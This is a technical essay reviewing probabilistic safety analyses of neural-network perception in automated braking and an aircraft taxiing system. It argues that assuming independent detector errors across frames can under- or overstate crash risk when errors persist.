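If the car loses sight of the obstacle while braking, it may speed up again, at up to 3.02 m/s². Salay and colleagues used a physical model and simulation to find the shortest interruption of braking that leads to a crash. It begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second. A hand calculation is consistent with this. A car that has been braking comfortably is still travelling at 7.9 m/s at that distance. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration, it is travelling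 at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and emergency braking at 2.86 m/s² takes 15.4 metres to stop it.

The brakes respond to the tracker, not directly to the detector, and the tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive missed frames. Adding five more frames brings the total to fourteen.

The tracker filters out short bursts of misses. A burst of nine frames or fewer has no effect on the brakes, and a longer burst of j frames leaves a gap of j − 9 frames in the tracker's output. The share of misses removed therefore depends on how long the bursts are. At a miss rate of 6.7%, which will turn out to be the relevant one, the tracker is without the car in about two frames per trillion if misses are independent. If they come in bursts with a mean length of ten frames, as in a two-state chain, it is without the car in 2.6% of frames, so the filter removes only about three-fifths of the misses.

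The count of fourteen also applies only if the detector has already found the stopped car at least once. Otherwise the tracker has no object to keep, and there is no nine-frame grace period. A car that keeps going at 40 km/h from the point where it should have started to brake can no longer stop in time after 1.2 seconds, or twelve frames.

### The binomial calculation

Salay and colleagues count an approach as hazardous if it contains at least fourteen misses, whether or not they are consecutive. If misses are independent, their number in 55 frames has a binomial distribution, and the linking expression is the upper tail of that distribution:

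P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, l)·p^l·(1 − p)^(55 − l), summed over l from 14 to 55.

Here C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose which l frames are the missed ones. (The paper first prints a more general version in which the sum starts at 1. That would be the probability of at least one miss, about 98% at the miss rate used here. The published results match a sum that starts at 14, so the 1 is evidently a slip.)

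The miss rate p comes from KITTI, a collection of recordings made in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear summer daylight. The test used frames with a car ahead, and only a failure to detect that car counted as a miss. Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes, so they separately tested scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
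|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

The upper bounds add a 99% confidence margin for the limited number of test frames, a margin that itself assumes independent frames. The weighted sum is

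0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ = 9.98 × 10⁻⁵.

The other two factors are rough and cautious. Salay and colleagues assume that every approach with fourteen misses ends in a crash, and that there is a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. At full speed the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so 1.11/500 = 0.0022 of all frames end such an approach. Multiplying the factors gives a bound of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or one crash in about 125 hours of driving. That rate would be far too high for a real car, but it is an upper bound for an academic detector, and the paper presents it as an illustration.

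Nearly nine-tenths of the 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ comes from the crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better in them. This is because three misses in only 67 frames leave a wide margin of error, which the binomial tail magnifies. With the measured miss rates in place of the upper bounds, the tail would be 6 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary scenes and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for crowded ones. A few thousand more crowded frames would therefore improve the bound a great deal, but it would still rest on the assumption of independence.

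Separating the scenes was still the right idea. The tail curves upwards at these miss rates, so by the convexity argument a single pooled rate would have made the result too low by a factor of more than five. But separating scenes by crowding protects against persistent errors only if crowding is what makes them persist, and there is no sign that it is.

### One car in a thousand

Suppose one stopped car in a thousand is invisible to the detector, perhaps because it has an odd shape or a dark surface that returns little laser light. For the other 999, the detector's misses are independent from frame to frame and occur at the measured rate.

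The overall miss rate in ordinary scenes rises from 5.2% to 5.3%. In a test of 1,479 frames, that adds one or two misses to about 77, which is well within the margin of error. But the detector misses each of these cars 55 times during an approach, so the probability of the hazardous pattern is at least 10⁻³, however well it detects every other car. This is 87 times the probability calculated for ordinary scenes and ten times the combined figure. With a stopped car every 500 metres, the automated car would meet a vehicle it cannot detect about once in twelve hours of driving.

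A frame-by-frame test can't reveal this, even if such a car is in the data. If all 1,546 test frames showed different cars, there would be a 79% chance that at least one was a car the detector always misses. It would appear as one miss among about eighty, indistinguishable from a miss that would have vanished a tenth of a second later. To tell them apart, engineers would have to follow each car through successive frames. If the detector always misses one stopped car in 10,000, those cars contribute as much risk as everything else in the calculation combined. To show with 99% confidence that the share is lower than this, engineers would have to follow about 46,000 different stopped cars and find none that the detector always misses.

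The same miss rate is compatible with far worse results. In each row of this table the detector misses 6.7% of frames, the upper bound for ordinary scenes:

| Pattern of misses | At least 14 misses in 55 frames | At least 14 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One car in 1,000 always missed, other misses independent | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Each car either always detected or always missed | 0.067 | 0.067 |
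| Each approach has either no misses or exactly 14 in a row | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The last row is the largest possible value, because it equals the bound np/k, here 55 × 0.067/14, which holds however the misses depend on each other. It is about 23,000 times the binomial figure. To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁴, the detector could miss at most about one frame in 40,000.

A real detector is unlikely to behave as in the last row, because no physical cause would stop its bursts at exactly fourteen frames. The second row is more plausible, because it requires only that a few vehicles look unlike those in the training data.

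### How far the cautious count helps

The top row of the table also shows how cautious it is to count any fourteen misses. Scattered misses rarely get past the tracker, and Salay and colleagues point out that two separate groups of nine would be harmless. Even fourteen misses in a row lead to a crash only if the resulting interruption comes at about the worst distance. Salay and colleagues include scattered misses because some broken sequences are dangerous too, and a simple count is certain to cover those.

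If misses are independent, the count of any fourteen gives a probability eight billion times higher than a requirement of fourteen in a row. This pessimistic choice offsets some of the optimism in assuming independence, and the two-state chain shows how much. From the previous section, the expected number of bursts that reach fourteen frames is

p·(1 − r)¹³·(1 + 41r).

With p = 0.067, this equals 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ at r = 0.6, where the mean burst length is 1.67 frames. Independent misses have a mean burst length of 1.07 frames, so lengthening the average burst by 0.6 frames is enough to cancel the factor of eight billion. At a mean of two frames, the expected number is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the binomial figure, and at a mean of ten frames it is 0.09.

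The three severe misses that Oboril and colleagues found with PointPillars lasted 5.7 frames on average, or more than a second. Three events from another dataset can't establish this detector's mean burst length on KITTI, but they suggest that 1.67 frames is optimistic.

The cautious count does not help with the car that the detector always misses. The detector misses it 55 times in a row, so the strict and loose requirements both give 10⁻³.

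### A separate formula for unusual cars

Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem at the end of their paper. They consider the independence assumption appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because missing an unusual car once probably means that all later detections will fail too. They conclude that typical and unusual cars need different linking expressions.

They leave these expressions to future work, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let f be the share of stopped cars that are unusual, and q the probability that the detector misses such a car, in which case it does so throughout the approach. Then

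P(pattern) = (1 − f)·B(p) + f·q,

where B(p) is the binomial tail for typical cars. If one car in a hundred is unusual and the detector misses a tenth of those, the second term is 10⁻³, and the first hardly matters.

Both f and q are hard to obtain. For the frequency of different colours and shapes, the paper suggests vehicle sales statistics. These would count black cars or three-wheelers well enough, but the relevant cars are those the detector handles badly, and they may not fit any category a person would think to list. The paper also suggests a systematic checklist of ways computer vision can go wrong, which should identify some of these cars. The rest stay in the ordinary category, where the formula treats their misses as independent. Salay and colleagues also recognize this weakness, and propose separating truly ordinary conditions from whatever is left over.

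### What later work does about persistence

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the stopped-car case with a camera-based detector, YOLOv5, which they test on individual road images. Their method searches for bad conditions instead of relying on engineers to name them. It sorts the images into ten groups by weather, road type, time of day and image quality. The detector was unreliable in two groups, dark city streets at night and overcast streets by day, and the car may not use it in either. This is a better way to choose conditions than guessing that crowds are difficult, but it still finds only conditions in which misses are frequent, because separate images don't show how long a miss lasts.

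In the remaining groups, the misperception rate is 0.23. Salvi and colleagues repeat the nine frames for the tracker and the five for the brakes, but use neither number in their calculation. They multiply 0.23 by the same 0.0022 and get 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, as if every miss caused a crash. This calculation is right if the detector either always finds a given car or always misses it. The binomial tail would have been more pessimistic. At a miss rate of 0.23, an approach contains almost thirteen misses on average, so the probability of at least fourteen is about 0.4, which is higher than 0.23. Assuming independence is cautious here only because the binomial tail ignores whether the misses are consecutive. Under the same assumption, the probability of fourteen in a row would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

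*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which misses do have a duration. Its co-authors include Oboril and Buerkle, who had planned to add error duration to their own collision model. The 2025 model does not divide time into frames. When the traffic requires the car to brake, the car either detects the hazard in time or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard leads after a random delay to late detection or an accident, unless the hazard resolves itself first. At higher speeds between intersections, the car leaves the overlooked state at a rate of 4,500 per hour, so the state lasts 0.8 seconds on average. At low speed within intersections, it lasts 2.9 seconds on average.

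This adds to the state whether detection is currently failing, which the binomial calculation leaves out. It also gives predictions that can be tested. If the delay is exponential, as the use of a single rate implies, 17% of the hazards that the car overlooks at higher speeds would go undetected for more than 1.4 seconds (fourteen frames in the stopped-car case), and only one in a thousand would go undetected for the full 5.5 seconds of that approach.

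With a single rate, though, the chance of recovery stays the same no matter how long the car has overlooked the hazard. The detector has no chance of recovery if it will never recognize the vehicle ahead, and an average of 0.8 seconds can easily hide a few such cases among many brief lapses. Popov and colleagues would need a second kind of overlooked state to model these cases, just as Salay and colleagues need a second linking expression.

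## An aircraft steered along a taxiway by a neural network

A car approaching a stopped vehicle only has to brake, so Salay and colleagues could judge the danger by counting missed frames. Steering requires a new decision in every frame, and each wrong decision moves the vehicle and changes which errors are dangerous next. A Markov chain can model this because its state includes the vehicle's position.

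In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built such a chain for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera pictures of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, which is the angle between its nose and that line. A controller uses these estimates to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the centre line to remain on the taxiway. It must also never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be difficult to manoeuvre.

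### From 11,108 images to a table of probabilities

Checking a 24-layer network on every possible image is not practical, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a memoryless perception model. They divided the taxiway into five bands (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the headings into three (straight, left and right). They ran the network on 11,108 images for which the true position and heading were known, and counted how often it reported each band.

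In 7,035 of these images the aircraft pointed straight ahead. The network read 4,748 of them as straight, 2,139 as turned left and 148 as turned right. Dividing by 7,035 gives 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. The other true headings give the remaining rows of the confusion matrix:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
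| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A second matrix does the same for position. Overall, the network put 70% of headings and 62% of positions in the right band.

### One step of the chain

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, so the correct action is to go straight. The chain first draws a position estimate, which is centre with probability 0.842, right with 0.148 and left with 0.010. It then draws a heading estimate from the first row of the table. The most likely mistake is a correct position with a heading read as left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. The controller then turns right. In the model, that one turn puts the aircraft in the right-hand band with its nose pointing right.

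Summing over all the combinations gives a probability of 0.614 that the aircraft goes straight, 0.266 that it turns right and 0.121 that it turns left. The next step starts from the aircraft's new position and heading, with new draws from the corresponding rows.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, the aircraft leaves the taxiway if it turns right by mistake (0.266), fails to correct its heading (0.199) and fails again (0.172), and the probability of this path is 0.009. PRISM, a model checker, adds up the probabilities of all the paths that break a limit. This turns test results for the network into the probability that the whole system breaks a limit, and it takes less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

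Badithela and colleagues had published the same construction in 2021, for the car that must stop next to a pedestrian. One of their results shows how much the product rule can affect the estimate. A car that starts at the highest speed has to slow down in each of ten steps. In the first nine, the detector must report a pedestrian or some other object, which has probability 12/15. In the last, it must report a pedestrian, which has probability 10/15. The chance of stopping in the right place is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.0895 (misprinted in the paper as 0.895). If the detector instead gave the pedestrian the same label in all ten steps, the car would stop in the right place whenever that label was correct, which is 67% of the time. Assuming independence is therefore pessimistic here if errors persist, as it was for the car without a tracker.

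### Where the assumptions enter

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that "the distribution of inputs to the network remains fixed over time", which lets them use the same matrices at every step of every run, whatever the weather. They also assume that the test images are "independently drawn samples from this fixed underlying distribution", which lets them treat 7,035 images as separate pieces of evidence when they estimate the first row of the table. If many of the images were neighbouring frames from a few drives, they would contain much less information.

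The second assumption matters most for the confidence intervals, which Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated with a tool called FACT. These intervals account for the limited number of images but not for dependence between errors. Within two hours, FACT could not go beyond a horizon of four steps.

The calculation also requires the images *within a run* to be conditionally independent given the position and heading, which neither stated assumption implies. This requirement enters through the code that draws the estimates, which uses only the true position and heading. A test set can meet both stated assumptions, with every image from a different day, while the images in any one run are almost identical.

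Păsăreanu and colleagues mention one more simplification in a footnote. The chain draws the position and heading estimates separately, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely, even though glare or a worn centre line could easily cause errors in both.

### Two safety limits, two directions

Under the published rules for the aircraft's motion, if the aircraft is already turned right, one more right turn breaks the heading limit. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight breaks this limit after two wrong turns in the same direction. Leaving the taxiway from the same starting position takes at least three moves, because the aircraft has to cross two bands first.

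Suppose errors persist, so that the network gives one fixed output for each true position and each true heading throughout a run. If it classifies a straight heading as left, it does so every time the aircraft is straight during that run. The outputs differ between runs in the published proportions, so a test set with one image from each run would produce the same confusion matrices. This is an extreme case, like the detector in the braking loop that never recovers.

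Applying the published rules to both versions, from the centre line and pointing straight, gives these probabilities:

| Event | Fresh draw at every step | One fixed answer per run |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Breaks the heading limit within 3 moves | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 4.1% |
| Breaks the heading limit within 29 moves | 25% | 1.6% |

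Over three moves, persistence makes the aircraft more than twice as likely to leave the taxiway, but slightly less likely to turn too far. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the first risk and slightly overestimates the second, with the same aircraft, network and images.

The aircraft leaves the taxiway when it fails to correct its heading twice in a row. If errors are drawn independently at each step, two separate errors must occur, and the chance of this is 3.4%. If the network's answers are fixed, the misread heading that caused the first failure can also cause the second, and the chance rises to 8.4%.

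The aircraft usually breaks the heading limit by mistakenly turning right twice in a row. The two errors occur at different true headings (straight, then right), so fixing the network's answer for one doesn't affect the other, and the chance of breaking the limit in two moves is the same in both versions. The versions differ at the third move. With fresh draws, an aircraft that the network read correctly in the first step can still be misread in the second and turn too far in the third. If the answers are fixed, an aircraft that goes straight in the first step keeps going straight. Fixing the answers therefore removes more risk than it adds by repeating errors.

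Over a long run, the second effect outweighs the first for both limits. With fresh draws, every step can produce a new error, so the aircraft is certain to break one of the limits eventually. With fixed answers, about 61% of runs never leave the centre line, and only 6% break a limit. From the sixth move on, assuming independence overestimates both probabilities.

The true behaviour must lie between these two versions. The lighting may stay the same for a whole run, but the view changes as the aircraft rolls forward, and some errors will change with it. The confusion matrices fit both versions equally well.

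### Ten photographs of the same place

Păsăreanu and colleagues also analysed a version with a run-time check for patterns of activity inside the network that had accompanied large errors on a separate set of images. If an image fails the check, the system discards it and reads the camera again. After ten failures in a row, it aborts or enters a safe mode.

The check rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%. Among the rest, the network was right about the heading 76% of the time, compared with 70% before, so the check does remove bad images. The model then treats each new reading as a fresh draw that fails with probability 0.179. The chance of ten failures in a row is

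0.179¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the probability of aborting is very small and take this as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well.

But in the model the aircraft does not move between readings. The ten images all show the taxiway from the same place in the same light. If the first reading fails because of glare, the second probably will too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of runs take place in glare, where the check rejects 90% of images, and that it rejects 5.2% in all other runs. The average is still 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.052 = 17.9%. The chance of ten rejections in a row is now

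0.15 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.85 × 0.052¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

This single-step probability is about one and a half million times the estimate that assumes independence. The convexity argument from the braking loop explains the difference, applied here to a tenth power. A run in glare has to pass the check at every step, so it would almost certainly abort within a few dozen steps, and the system would be unavailable on about 15% of runs.

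Because an abort is not an accident, assuming independence here hides a loss of availability more than a danger. It also creates a less visible safety problem. The model treats an image that passes on a re-reading as being as reliable as any other accepted image, but in glare, the one image in ten that passes may be less reliable. The published figures cannot be used to check this, because they combine the accepted images from all conditions.

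### A separate matrix for each lighting condition

An obvious fix is to include the lasting condition in the state. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a confusion matrix for each group. The network read the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

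The separate matrices also explain much of the 0.304. Among bright images of a centred, straight aircraft, the network classified 964 correctly and only 44 as centred but turned left. Among dark ones, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as turned left. This error happens mostly in the dark, which persists from frame to frame, whereas the original chain draws the error independently in each frame.

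Watson and colleagues define a scenario as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. They then calculate the worst-case probability of breaking either limit over two scenarios, given that the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

| Lighting over 40 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
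| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to the original method. It describes an aircraft in light that is randomly bright or dark at each step, with probabilities proportional to the numbers of bright and dark images.

As an average, 0.307 is not bad. If both papers used the same images, the overall heading accuracy of 70% implies that about 57% of them are dark. If each run were entirely bright or entirely dark in that proportion, at most 33% of runs would fail. The opposing effects of persistence nearly cancel here. But no individual run has a risk near 31% unless the light changes on the way. An operator who saw only that figure might reject the system altogether, when the separate figures suggest allowing it in daylight and keeping it out of the dark. (Watson and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers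 come from a coarse model and should not be taken literally.)

The method also works when nobody knows in advance how the light will change. For each scenario, a matrix A holds the probabilities of moving between safe states over the 20 steps, and a vector b holds the probability of failure from each starting state. Two scenarios in sequence have the matrix A₁A₂ and the vector b₁ + A₁b₂. The vector adds the probability of failing in the first scenario to the probability of surviving it and then failing in the second. Long sequences can be computed the same way, without new model checking.

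For sequences of unknown order, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that every scenario preserves among the runs that survive it. If each scenario fails with probability at most ε whenever it starts from such positions, then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This bound has the same form as the formula for at least one error in independent frames, but it does not assume that scenarios are independent, because ε limits the chance of failure in each scenario given that the aircraft has survived so far, whatever the light was before. For repeated bright scenarios, they prove the bound with ε = 0.01, which gives a failure probability of at most 9.6% over ten scenarios, or 200 steps. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios.

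Within a scenario, Watson and colleagues still assume that the current lighting and the aircraft's band fully determine the distribution of estimates, and the chain makes a fresh draw from that distribution at every step. Their matrices cover position and heading jointly, so they capture errors that affect both at once. But if a worn stretch of centre line misleads the network for ten steps in daylight, the bright matrix spreads those errors thinly over all bright steps, just as the original matrix did with errors caused by darkness. Like Salay and colleagues' division of road scenes by crowding, the method accounts only for the sources of persistent error that someone has identified.

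### Intervals in place of single probabilities

Another repair is to give each entry of the perception model a confidence interval instead of an exact probability, as Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. The model checker then uses the worst values inside the intervals to compute a lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

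They also address the assumption that the distribution is fixed. Before using the system somewhere new, engineers collect runs there and count the estimates the network produces in each state. They then use Bayesian statistics to calculate from these counts the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. The safety bound stays the same, and the new data determine how much confidence to place in it.

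Peper and colleagues tested this on an invented navigation task and on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. In the navigation task, confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the original environment. When they added a bias to the position estimates large enough to reduce the success rate from 100% to 51% or less, confidence fell to zero. They left out smaller biases, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model, so the test shows only that the method detects large changes. The reported confidence is the median over all states, so the fit may be worse in up to half of them. Their formal guarantee applies to the minimum, which is more cautious.

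Their model still draws the environment afresh at every time step. The validation also misses any dependence between steps, because it counts the estimates in each state and ignores their order. An airport where every run is either all bright or all dark could produce the same counts as one where the light changes at random from step to step, and the validation would then assign both the same confidence.

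The worst-case choice gives some protection, because a model checker that can pick any values inside the intervals can pick the same bad values at every step, as would happen under a lasting condition such as darkness. This works only if the intervals are wide enough to include the accuracy under that condition, and intervals from pooled data are too narrow. With 11,108 images, a 99% confidence interval for TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy runs from about 69% to 71%, but accuracy is 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones. Collecting more images of the same mixture would narrow the interval, leaving both values even further outside it.

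*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses TaxiNet as one of four test cases for a shield, a program that runs alongside the controller and blocks actions that might be unsafe. An interval for an error rate can mean that the true rate is unknown but the same throughout a run, or that it can take any value in the interval at each step. Scarbro and Mangal explicitly adopt the second reading, which includes every case covered by the first and is easier to compute while the system is running.

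For any given error rates, however, the shield treats successive readings as independent evidence about the aircraft's state. With the heading figures above, a reading of "left" is about three times as likely if the aircraft is turned left as if it is straight (0.957/0.304). If the heading does not change, ten such readings in a row would shift the odds by a factor of about 95,000. But if the same shadow caused all ten, they provide little more evidence than one reading, and the shield would be almost certain that the aircraft is turned left when it is not. Slightly wider intervals would not prevent this.

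Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, drop probabilities. They train a network to generate camera images from the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting, and aim to prove that the vehicle is safe for every value of those quantities within a given range. The lighting was constant within each training run, but in the system to be verified it can take any value at each step. This includes constant lighting, so persistence cannot make the result optimistic as long as the range includes the real conditions. It can make the result pessimistic, because a vehicle that is safe in steady light of any brightness may still fail under flickering that never occurs in practice. For aircraft taxiing, they have so far measured only how faithful the generated images are and have not attempted the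 proof.

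## Emergency braking: a model compared with 500 simulated drives

Engineers can test a memoryless model by running the closed loop many times and comparing the number of failures with the model's prediction. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. Their model predicts a range for the probability of a safe run, and the observed result fell within it. This is weaker evidence for the independence assumption than it looks, and the method's error bars also assume independence.

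### The car and its brakes

The model updates the distance d to the obstacle and the car's speed v once per time step τ:

- new d = d − τ·v
- new v = v − τ·b

The deceleration b can be zero, light or maximum. The controller chooses between them with two quantities. The time to collision is d/v. The warning index is

(d − v²/2a) / (2v),

where a is the maximum deceleration and v²/2a is the distance the car needs for a full stop. The index compares the room left over with the distance the car covers in two seconds, a typical driver's reaction time. If both quantities are below fixed thresholds, the car brakes as hard as it can. If only one is, it brakes lightly. A run is unsafe if the distance ever falls to five metres.

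If the detector misses the obstacle, the car does not brake in that step, so each miss leaves it less room to stop. A single miss is not fatal here, unlike for the earlier car without a tracker, but this car has no tracker to make up for misses either.

### When misses add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, runs ten steps a second and brakes at 8 m/s² whenever it detects the obstacle. It needs 25 braking steps to stop. With no misses it travels 26 metres, so it stops 19 metres short of the five-metre limit. A miss at full speed adds two metres to the distance travelled, and a miss after the car has slowed adds less.

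Let Nᵢ be the number of misses while the car still needs i braking steps. Its speed is then 0.8i m/s, so each of those misses costs 0.08i metres, and the car crashes if

0.08 × (1·N₁ + 2·N₂ + … + 25·N₂₅) ≥ 19.

If misses are independent, each Nᵢ equals n with probability (1 − p)·pⁿ. If misses are perfectly correlated within a run, the detector either sees the obstacle throughout the run or never sees it, so the car crashes with probability p.

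| Miss rate | Crash probability, independent misses | Crash probability, one fixed answer per run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.60 |

When misses are independent, they average out within a run, so nearly every run gets about the same amount of braking. When misses persist from one step to the next, the amount of braking varies more between runs. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the failure rate when the average amount of braking is comfortably enough, and overestimates it when the average is clearly too little. In this example, the switch from underestimating to overestimating happens at a miss rate of about 40%.

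### From detection rates to a range of probabilities

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023), by some of the same researchers, had pointed out that a cautious model of perception is hard to build because its parameters come from data and can affect safety in complicated ways. The 2025 method deals with this in three steps.

It first divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and counts how often the detector finds the obstacle in each. This gives one detection rate per bin, much like a row of the TaxiNet confusion matrix.

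The next step replaces each rate with a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. For independent trials, the interval contains the true rate with at least the stated confidence. The whole model holds only if all the intervals are right at once. To make that probability at least 1 − α with |S| bins, each interval gets the confidence level 1 − α/|S|. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most α, by the same bound as for at least one miss in a run. With 42 bins and an overall level of 95%, each interval needs a level of about 99.9%.

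The last step accounts for how the rate varies within a bin. An interval for the average rate between 30 and 35 metres may not contain the rate at exactly 35 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to all the data and extend each interval at both ends by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin.

The widening can be large. In a preliminary study, they used an artificial detector with a known detection probability at distance x of

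1/(1 + e^(0.1·(x − 35))).

This is 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 82% at 20 metres. It changes by 12 percentage points across a five-metre bin centred on 35 metres, so the interval widens by 12 points in each direction.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which some transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals and some transitions are choices with no probabilities attached. The choices arise because the model also divides distance and speed into a grid, and a car somewhere in one cell may move to any of several others. A model checker finds which choices and probabilities make a safe run least likely and which make it most likely. For example, if each detection probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the probability of ten detections in a row lies between 0.03 and 0.35.

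Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, if the widening is large enough, the true probability of a safe run lies between the two extremes with probability at least 1 − α. The abstract of the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), likewise claims that the model is cautious "with a user-specified probability".

### The two sets of drives

The obstacle in CARLA was a red Toyota Prius, and the detector was a version of YOLO11, a fast neural network for recognizing objects. Cleaveland and colleagues built the model from 181,000 records of distance and detection, collected in 500 drives that started about 210 metres from the obstacle and held a constant 6 m/s. They then ran another 500 drives with the braking system switched on, starting at 50 metres and 20 m/s, and report that 330 (66%) ended in crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 62%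 to 70%.

They describe this interval as the chance of a collision but compare the models in terms of safety. If "crashes" is meant literally, the models should reproduce a 34% chance of a safe run, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.38. An earlier study, *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021), supports this reading. It used the same braking rule, simulator and type of car, and defined the collision chance as one minus the probability of no collision. In that study, 20 of 300 drives from 160 metres ended in a crash. A much higher rate from 50 metres is plausible, because the car has only 45 metres to stop. That takes an average deceleration of 4.4 m/s² from the first frame, when the detector may not yet have found the obstacle.

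The 2025 study compared four ways of modelling the detector:

| Model of the detector | Did its range contain the observed result? |
|---|---|
| Full method | Yes, at every bin width |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| Intervals taken from the logistic regression | Not with small bins |
| One detection rate per bin, with no intervals | Never |

The model in the last row follows a later version of Badithela and colleagues' approach. It still gives a range because of the open choices in the grid, but the range is narrower.

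### Where the proof needs fresh draws

The proof starts by defining, for each system state x, a fixed probability that the detector finds the obstacle. The state includes the car's motion, such as its distance and speed, but not earlier detections, so the model is memoryless, like the original TaxiNet chain.

If misses persist, the fixed probability still exists as an average over many runs, and the intervals can still contain it, but the conclusion about whole runs no longer follows. Suppose the detector in the invented car above sees the obstacle throughout 80% of runs and never sees it in the rest. The true detection rate is then 80% at every distance. Even with an interval as generous as 70% to 90%, the highest crash probability the model allows is about 6%, because it treats misses as independent and their rate can be at most 30%. The real crash probability is 20%, which is outside the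 model's range for the whole run even though every interval contains the true detection rate.

The network always produces the same output for the same image, so the probabilities represent differences between images taken at the same distance, such as changes in light or background. Those differences often last for many frames.

Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues had already observed in 2021 that successive detections are correlated, because the weather and the car's position are similar from one frame to the next. Their model of an older YOLO network therefore conditioned each detection on the distance and the last three outcomes. They also filtered the detector's output, passing a detection to the brakes only if at least two of the last three frames contained one. The 2025 study describes no such filter, and its model conditions only on the state of the car.

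Remembering the last three outcomes gives eight possible histories, so the 42 bins would become 336 cases. Each case would need its own confidence interval, estimated from fewer frames and at a stricter confidence level. The longer memory would represent short bursts of misses but not the full length of longer ones. From the third consecutive miss on, the chance of recovery at a given distance would stay the same, as it does throughout a burst in the two-state chain.

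### How severe the test was

The full method's success in CARLA shows that nothing in this setting, including persistence, pushed the result outside the predicted range. This is less informative the wider the range is, since a range from 0 to 1 would always contain the result. In the study with the artificial detector, Cleaveland and colleagues describe their ranges as quite conservative for larger bins. They could shrink the widening to 70% of its full size there without losing the true value.

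That study cannot test independence, because the artificial detector is designed to make a new random draw in every frame. It shows that the method works with coarse bins and limited data when the assumption holds. The CARLA experiment does test independence, but its agreement at several bin widths is weaker evidence than several separate successes would be, because every comparison used the same 181,000 records and the same 500 braking drives.

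The high crash rate also makes persistence hard to notice. In the invented loop, a miss rate of about 46% gives a crash probability of 0.66 if misses are independent and 0.46 if each run has one fixed answer. A fairly wide range could contain both values. At a miss rate of 20%, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about a hundred, so a test from a greater distance, with few crashes, would reveal much more about persistence. An even cleaner test would keep the detection rates fixed and change only the length of the bursts, as the simulations in the next section do.

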